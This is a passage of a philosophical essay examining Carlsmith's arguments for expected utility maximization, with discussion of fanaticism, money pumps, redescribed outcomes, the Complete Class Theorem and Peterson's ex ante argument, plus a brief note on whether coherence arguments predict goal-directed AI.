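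But we can link the two inferior games with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the game here saves one person and the distant game saves 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. If it lands tails, the results are swapped. Each game still has the right odds on its own, but together they always save 2 × 2ⁿ people, as many as two copies of the better game, so the better pair is no better. Limiting the premise to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids this contradiction, but Russell asks what could justify the limit, since the idea behind the premise seems to apply equally to all gambles.

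Fanatics can also be money-pumped. Suppose one of them holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with one extra life added to every prize. Any prize they win will be finite, so they will then pay $100 to exchange it for a new ordinary game. They foresee this and prefer the ticket they have, so they pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange. Kosonen points out that they have paid to keep something they could have kept for nothing. Carlsmith links to related results by Paul Christiano showing that unbounded utilities can't be combined with other plausible principles. Problems like these weaken the case that fanaticism is the consistent option, though they arise only with infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas the problems for bounded utility arise with ordinary finite gambles.

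### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but it is difficult to decide how small they must be. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and more recently the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested one in 2 quadrillion. A cutoff that low leaves most of the problem unsolved, because if utility is unbounded, a chance just above the cutoff of a large enough payoff can still outweigh any sure good.

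Ignoring small probabilities conflicts with Independence, wherever the cutoff is set. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that it also violates Continuity, and that people who do it can be exploited as a result. Suppose your cutoff is one in 10,000, and you prefer a 1 in 6,000 chance of saving a million people to saving one person for certain. If you must first win a coin toss to get either option, the chance of saving the million falls to 1 in 12,000. You now ignore that chance, and pay to exchange it for an even chance of saving one person. If you win the toss, the chance of saving the million is 1 in 6,000 again, and you pay to switch back. This is the money pump that Carlsmith used against people who accept each coin toss but refuse the chain.

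Small chances can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if each operator treats their own chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators could avoid this by considering their chance of success as a group. But then whether an operator should fire depends on how many others are in the same position, even if they are far away and the operator can't influence them.

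## Can anything be called a maximizer?

Arguments from consistency are meant to show that people who refuse B have preferences that don't fit together. That criticism would be empty if we could make any behaviour fit, and Carlsmith ends part 1 by answering the objection that we can. The objection arises because defenders of EUM generally claim only that ideally rational people choose as if they calculated expected utilities, so that a maximizer with some set of probabilities and utilities would make the same choices. No sensible person, Carlsmith writes, thinks we should do the calculation before every decision.

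It seems suspiciously easy to find probabilities and utilities that make any behavior count as maximizing expected utility. A rock could be maximizing a utility function that ranks sitting still highest. A madman who twitches at random could be maximizing one that assigns 1 to twitching exactly this way in this situation and 0 to everything else. Someone who pays a dollar each time to trade an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear, and the pear for an apple seems to have fallen for a money pump. But perhaps they prefer oranges to apples at the first trade, pears to oranges at the second, and apples to pears at the third.

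In Carlsmith's remaining case, by contrast, someone chooses B and congratulates themselves on maximizing expected utility. But if they really value saving one life above saving a thousand, they have failed to maximize it.

Carlsmith replies that these cases run two questions together. One is whether a physical system has preferences about some set of alternatives, and how we could tell what they are. He thinks this is hard and leaves it open. The other is whether we can represent every set of preferences as maximizing expected utility. He thinks this is easy, and that the answer is no. If someone prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies, their utility function would have to satisfy

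u(puppies) > u(flowers) > u(mud) > u(puppies)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself.

Carlsmith thinks the rock and the madman seem troubling only because we have no general way to identify a system's preferences, so we accept any that would fit its behaviour. A rock plausibly has none. For the other case, Carlsmith imagines that God takes the madman to a realm beyond the world and shows him two buttons. Button A creates a world in which he twitches exactly as he did, and button B creates one in which he is sane and healthy. If he truly preferred his own twitches to everything else, he would reliably press A. Instead, he would twitch until he hit a button by accident.

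This shows that the madman has no special liking for his twitches, but it doesn't show that no utility function fits him. If he is indifferent between all possible worlds, every world has the same utility and any button maximizes it. Total indifference also satisfies all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Carlsmith says randomizing or flailing around isn't enough to meet conditions like these, but that is true only if the madman isn't indifferent. He presumably isn't, since most people would rather be healthy, but that is a judgement about his preferences, which Carlsmith left open.

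Carlsmith is more persuasive when he turns to his own choices. If he chose A, he could insist that he was still a maximizer who valued one life above a thousand. If he lost money trading fruit in a circle, he could say that he likes it when fruit changes hands. These descriptions might let him avoid the word "irrational". But if he really wanted to save lives or get fruit, they don't help him, because he has still done worse at that than he could have.

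### How finely can we describe an outcome?

The easy answer depends on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose we distinguish "puppies when the alternative is flowers" from "puppies when the alternative is mud". The person who seemed to prefer things in a circle now has four outcomes in a line, and we can give them utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

puppies (not flowers) > flowers > mud > puppies (not mud)

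Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the same trick works for any circle. Transitivity therefore rules out nothing until we decide which descriptions to allow, and we can't decide that without some view of what the person cares about. So Carlsmith's easy question can't be separated from his hard one as neatly as part 1 suggests. He more or less accepts this in part 3, where he says people may distinguish worlds with "apples at t1" from worlds with "apples at t3" if they like, and asks whether they really prefer one to the other.

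We can't ban all fine-grained descriptions, because some of them are reasonable. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular if we count staying at home as a single outcome, but consistent if we distinguish staying at home as a coward from staying at home with honour.

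In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses Maurice's case to challenge the moderate Humean view, named after David Hume, that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. He argues that this view is unstable because, if Maurice may distinguish any outcomes he likes and prefer any one to any other, no combination is irrational either. Broome would therefore treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the time at which someone holds an apple probably isn't, in which case the fruit trader is irrational after all.

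Filipović objects that Broome's test is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we must already know whether Maurice can rationally prefer to avoid that feeling. The test also conflicts with Carlsmith's claim that EUM leaves people to decide for themselves what is worth what, because it requires a theory of which things are worth caring about.

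James Dreier hopes to avoid such a theory. In *Rational preference* (1996), he asks what "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to be an account of practical rationality, and he is sympathetic to the Humean view. He proposes that a person who redescribes their options takes on further preferences, which we can check. Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home is cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent.

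In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) argues that the test can give the wrong result. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no wish to stay at home instead of skiing, even in the imagined case, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

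The obvious repair is to split Rome, rather than home, into two outcomes and ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou accepts that Dreier could extend the test this way, but thinks the test would then be too demanding, because people would have to check every such imaginary comparison before they could call themselves rational.

Filipović objects that Dreier's test is too easy to pass. Herb, for example, invests only to make money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. He can still pass the test by preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen.

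But Carlsmith's question to the fruit trader also applies to Herb. If Herb cares only about returns, it doesn't matter to him which shares he turned down, and the finer description misstates his aim. If it does matter to him, he has an odd second aim, which makes him eccentric but not inconsistent. Carlsmith can accept that result, but it means that whether the theorems show Herb to be inconsistent depends on what he wants.

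In practice we often know enough about what people want to tell whether they are maximizing. Schwarz makes this point in his textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. He agrees that no behaviour by itself conflicts with EUM, but he compares EUM to scientific hypotheses that we can test only together with background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, so we can call a bad move a mistake.

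Schwarz thinks free description has a more serious problem, which he illustrates with a case from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preferences, because the coin toss has the average of the two utilities and an average can't exceed both. Utilities can fit her preferences if the outcomes also include whether she allocated the treat fairly. But von Neumann's method of measuring utility uses lotteries between outcomes. It would now require a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without any element of chance" and "Ben gets the treat without any element of chance", which is impossible.

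Carlsmith's scenes with God avoid this difficulty. In part 3 the outcomes are entire worlds, and God tosses his coin outside them, so he can use it to choose between a world where the mother simply gives the treat to Abbie and one where she simply gives it to Ben. Maurice can likewise compare a world where he turns down Rome to stay at home with one where he climbs a mountain. These scenes serve much the same purpose as Dreier's imaginary choices and have the same drawback. Nobody makes these choices, so the evidence for a person's preferences must come largely from what they say or think they would do.

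### Stabbing a pencil into your eye

Carlsmith admits in part 4 that we can rationalize almost anything by redescribing a person's beliefs, as well as their values. He discusses the Complete Class Theorem, which starts with a utility function and a set of possible worlds. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in another. Roughly, according to the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the worlds.

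In Carlsmith's example, a farmer values only apples, at one unit each. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting apples yields only carrots, while planting carrots yields five apples. A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal expects 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still Pareto optimal, because no other option does as well on the weird farm. We can represent a farmer who plants carrots as a maximizer by pretending that they give the weird farm a probability of at least two thirds.

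The theorem does exclude leaving the field bare, which yields nothing on either farm. But if we add a third world, where the gods reward farmers who plant nothing, leaving it bare becomes Pareto optimal too. Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, suggested by Katja Grace. You are sitting at your desk, and in one possible world the gods will reward you as much as possible if you stab the nearest pencil into your eye. Stabbing yourself is then Pareto optimal, and it would maximize expected utility for someone who believed strongly enough in that world. He notes that we could say the same of any pattern of random twitching.

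The madman may now have ordinary values. He could want good health and believe that twitching will make him healthy, so asking what he would prefer beyond the world no longer settles the matter. Carlsmith's hard question therefore has to cover beliefs as well as preferences. Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of EUM because it rules out many policies in simple examples, but it does this only because those examples contain so few worlds.

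Carlsmith cites a 2018 post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah for the twitching case. He also mentions a dispute over whether such theorems can be used to predict how advanced AI will behave, but doesn't join it. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that they can, and that capable systems will tend to act like maximizers with goals. Shah and Richard Ngo reply that the theorems can't show this, in Shah's case because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace accepts that premise in AI Impacts' 2021 *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but argues that pressure towards consistency still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum post, responds to Shah that if modelling something as a maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will at least look goal-directed to whoever is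 using the model. Training may also lead AI systems to pursue goals, since developers already reward them for the results they achieve.

### Can the theorems guide a choice?

Another objection to the theorems is that they construct a person's utilities from the person's choices, so they seem unable to help anyone who doesn't yet know what to choose. Carlsmith discusses this in part 2 using the gardener whose garden is worth ten walks, and who should therefore go for a walk only if the probability of deer is below 10%.

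Suppose the gardener has heard about the deer only from gossip at the village pub, and objects that nobody can estimate their probability. Carlsmith answers that the gardener still has to walk or stay. If they want to be consistent with EUM, they treat the probability as below 10% by walking and above 10% by staying, whatever they say about it. If they instead put the probability at 1% but refuse to compare gardens with walks, then by going for the walk they treat the garden as worth less than 100 walks. He concludes that we can't skip assigning probabilities and utilities when it is hard, because we already take a stance on them with every choice.

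However, one choice doesn't reveal much about the gardener's stance. If the gardener refuses to give either number and stays at home, we learn only that the probability of deer, multiplied by the garden's value in walks, is at least 1. Carlsmith observes that the gardener might think the probability is 1% and the garden is worth 150 walks, or that the probability is 10% and the garden is worth 15. The product is 1.5 in both cases.

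Further choices can separate the two. We could let the gardener choose between winning a million dollars if the deer come and winning it by drawing the one winning ball from an urn of 20. The urn gives a 5% chance, so they should choose it if they think the deer have a 1% chance of coming, and bet on the deer if they think the chance is 10%. We could also ask whether they would give up 20 walks to keep out deer that are certain to come. They should if the garden is worth 150 walks to them, but not if it is worth 15. These tests assume that the money is worth the same to the gardener whether or not the deer come, and that one walk is as good as another. We would learn nothing from the tests if we could redescribe the money and the walks as freely as the apples.

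Carlsmith promises only limited guidance from EUM. If the gardener's answers conflict, EUM requires them to change something but doesn't specify what. He describes EUM as a kind of harmony among decisions. People can reach it by settling their probabilities and utilities and then choosing, or by making choices that satisfy the conditions and deriving the probabilities and utilities from those choices. The theorems don't settle whether to spend money on bed nets or on preventing existential catastrophe, so people still have to look at the stakes and decide.

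Carlsmith's answer to the complaint that anything can be called a maximizer is hard to reconcile with his answer about the madman. He writes that you express values and beliefs "with every movement of your mind and body", which would include a twitch. The difference between the madman and the gardener is that the gardener is trying to choose consistently. The argument about taking a stance applies only to people who already want their choices to fit EUM, so it can't give anyone else a reason to want that.

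### Peterson's argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson wants an argument in which utilities come first. A forum post about his work, *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, explains that he calls the usual approach "ex post", because it starts from stated preferences between risky acts, and his own "ex ante", because the person begins with probabilities and utilities and uses them to form those preferences. Carlsmith presents a version of the argument in part 3. It makes four assumptions:

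- If every outcome of an act has utility u, the act has utility u.
- If one act leads to a better outcome than another in every state, and the states are equally probable under both, it is the better act.
- We can divide any decision into equally probable states without changing the utilities of the acts.
- For any small loss t in one of two equally probable outcomes, some gain b in the other exactly makes up for it, whatever the utilities were to begin with.

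It follows that b must equal t. Take a gamble on a coin toss, subtract t from the outcome on heads and add b to the outcome on tails. By the last assumption, the new gamble is as good as the old one. Now subtract t from tails and add b to heads, which again leaves the gamble equally good. Each outcome has now changed by b − t. If b were larger than t, both outcomes would be better than at the start, so the gamble would be better too, and if b were smaller, the gamble would be worse.

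We can therefore move utility between equally probable states, one unit at a time, until every state has the same amount. Suppose puppies have a utility of 9 and frogs 4, and a lottery gives a 20% chance of puppies and an 80% chance of frogs. Divided into five equally probable states, the lottery has utilities of 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Moving four units from the first state, one to each of the others, leaves 5 in every state, so the lottery has a utility of 5, which is its expected utility. The same procedure turns option B into a guaranteed utility of 10. This is Carlsmith's urn argument with units of utility in place of people.

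Carlsmith finds this weaker than the other arguments, because the last assumption is incompatible with a bounded utility function. If utility can't exceed 1 and a coin toss already gives 1 on both heads and tails, nothing could make up for a loss on heads. So anyone who uses bounded utility to avoid fanaticism, as Carlsmith is inclined to do, can't rely on this argument.

Peterson's assumption also rules out Buchak's kind of caution. Someone who squares probabilities needs a gain of three units in the better outcome of a coin toss to make up for losing one unit in the worse, but only a third of a unit in the worse outcome to make up for losing one in the better. The gain they need depends on which outcome was better to begin with, and the assumption forbids that. A person who refuses B because of the bare ground in Carlsmith's city would reject this assumption as readily as they reject Independence.

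Peterson must also explain where the utilities come from, if not from choices between gambles. They might measure how good outcomes are, independently of what anyone prefers. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports his view that such a theory could assess choices of a new kind but couldn't guide action, because people can't use facts about betterness in their practical reasoning. That seems too pessimistic about A and B, where we can count the lives and many people would agree that each matters equally. His view is more plausible for the gardener, who has no common unit for comparing the garden with walks until they decide how many walks it is worth.
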